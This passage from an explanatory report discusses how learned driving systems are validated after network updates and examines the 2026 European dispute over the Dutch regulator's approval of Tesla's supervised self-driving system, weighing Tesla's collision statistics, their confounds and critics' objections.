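| Different tyres, brakes or vehicle weight | Tests of the limiter's code | Response time, full lead braking, wet road, cut-in |
| New limiter parameters | Sensor errors, braking measurements | Check that the proof covers the new values, then all five tests |

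The short run of the other tests checks for mistakes in installing the network, such as a new version that expects its inputs in a different order. A larger network on the same processor could also delay the limiter, which would invalidate the timing evidence for claim 2.

Regression tests repeat a fixed set of situations after each change and compare the results with the previous version's. Engineers can run both networks on recorded drives and look for large differences in the demanded acceleration. This finds many changes with little effort, but the gap to the vehicle ahead in a recording does not respond to the new network's commands, so engineers also need simulations in which it does.

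If a manufacturer replaces the network after a million kilometres without an incident, that distance still counts as evidence about the brakes and the radar, but not towards the zero-incident distance for the new network's behaviour. A manufacturer that retrains the network monthly therefore has to restart that count each time.

### The dispute over Tesla's approval in Europe

In 2026, European authorities had to decide how much evidence was enough for a learned system that controls both steering and speed. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over at once, and RDW stresses that they remain responsible.

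Tesla needed exemptions because the system does not meet all of UN Regulation No. 171. Tesla's evidence page, *Article 39*, lists five requests. Two would let the system start manoeuvres itself, on motorways and on other roads, without prompting the driver to hold the wheel. The others concern manoeuvres while a driver seems distracted, stronger sideways acceleration, and driving above the speed limit to match the traffic. Tesla argues that its network learned from human driving to keep safe distances, and that its way of planning is incompatible with deterministic rules. The claim of incompatibility is too broad for car following, since Brosowsky's limiter applies a deterministic rule to a learned command.

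The company's main evidence is statistical. These are its 2025 figures for major collisions per million miles. The manually driven Teslas all had safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road type | North America, system on | North America, manual | Europe, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban through road | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
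| Local access road | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

The rates with the system on are 40 to 69% lower than those for manual driving in North America. Compared with manual driving in Europe, the system shows no advantage on motorways and one that is not statistically significant on local roads. The figures with the system on also exclude collisions that an alert driver prevented, so they describe the driver and the system together.

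Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. These factors could change the result substantially. Suppose a tenth of manual miles are in conditions with five times the ordinary collision rate, and drivers never use the system there. The overall collision rate for manual driving is then 40% higher than the ordinary rate, so a system exactly as safe as a human driver appears 29% safer.

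Tesla's European test cars covered 993,940 miles without a major or minor collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". By the zero-incident rule, the upper limit on the collision rate is about 3 per million miles, which is higher than any of the European manual rates that Tesla lists. At those manual rates, ordinary drivers of recent Teslas would be expected to have about one collision over the same distance and mix of roads, with a 35% chance of none. Tesla's trained drivers also had no collisions in almost 2 million miles of manual driving, so the absence of collisions with the system on may be due as much to the drivers as to the system.

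On fixed routes through six European cities, Tesla's system passed about 99% of more than 230,000 scenario tests, and Tesla classed no events as safety-critical. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or legal. There were 2,267 failures, nearly four per run of about an hour, although one takeover may count in more than one scenario. The scenarios include roundabouts, crossings and traffic lights, but there is no separate category for hard braking by a lead vehicle or for a close cut-in. Tesla's videos of emergency braking on a track show that the car can succeed, but not how often it does.

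RDW also used other evidence. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data, and compared European test cars using the system with recent Teslas without it. This comparison avoids applying North American results to Europe, where, RDW says, Tesla uses different software. RDW also changed Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly.

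In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", citing the system's strict driver monitoring. In June, RDW softened this to "at least as safe as".

By then, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW, which does not define the phrase. If "relevant incidents" covers every major collision as Tesla counts them, the record is strong evidence, because manually driven Teslas would have had about four over that distance on a typical European mix of roads. The record is weak evidence if the phrase covers only deaths, since the expected number would be below 0.2 even at the US rate.

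The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, objected within a week of the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asked for published evidence that the system improves safety beyond what mandatory emergency braking and lane keeping achieve. It cited US insurance research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit from assisted driving. Tesla's comparison with cars that have emergency braking addresses this question, but it has the weaknesses described above.

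Several of ETSC's nine questions concern the driver: how much hands-off driving slows reactions, whether the car detects a phone in the driver's hand, and how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. Overreliance is hard to assess in an 18-month programme with trained testers, because customers become complacent in ways that testers do not. ETSC also asked about testing at night and about the US investigation into the system's failure to detect impaired cameras.

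In June, ETSC (2026) urged transport ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until they had public answers. The council pointed out that Europe has no independent crash investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board, so one country might not learn from a crash in another. RDW later said it would contact the authorities in a country that had adopted its approval if a problem arose there, but this is a looser arrangement than a common duty to investigate and publish.

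The quality of Tesla's data was also disputed. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch regulators statistics that independent researchers regard as misleading marketing. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied being misled. Both accounts could be right, if Tesla presented poor statistics and RDW based its decision on other data. Outsiders can't check, because RDW treats much of what manufacturers submit as commercially sensitive.

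The published evidence does not show that the system is more dangerous than manual driving, or that it is safer in Europe. RDW could narrow the disagreement without revealing trade secrets by defining what counts as a relevant incident and publishing the number of collisions and driver takeovers for each type of road.

Tesla has since changed the system, which it now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. It tightened driver monitoring and now lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, this lowers the top setting from 120 to 88 km/h and the braking distance at 7 m/s² from 79 to 43 m. RDW assessed the update, found no negative effect on how the system drives, and left the approval document unchanged, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The lower speed setting is safer for following, but records from before the update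 come from a slightly different system.

EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted driving technology. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission still requires further safety changes before approval. France, previously one of the strongest critics, now intends to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted.
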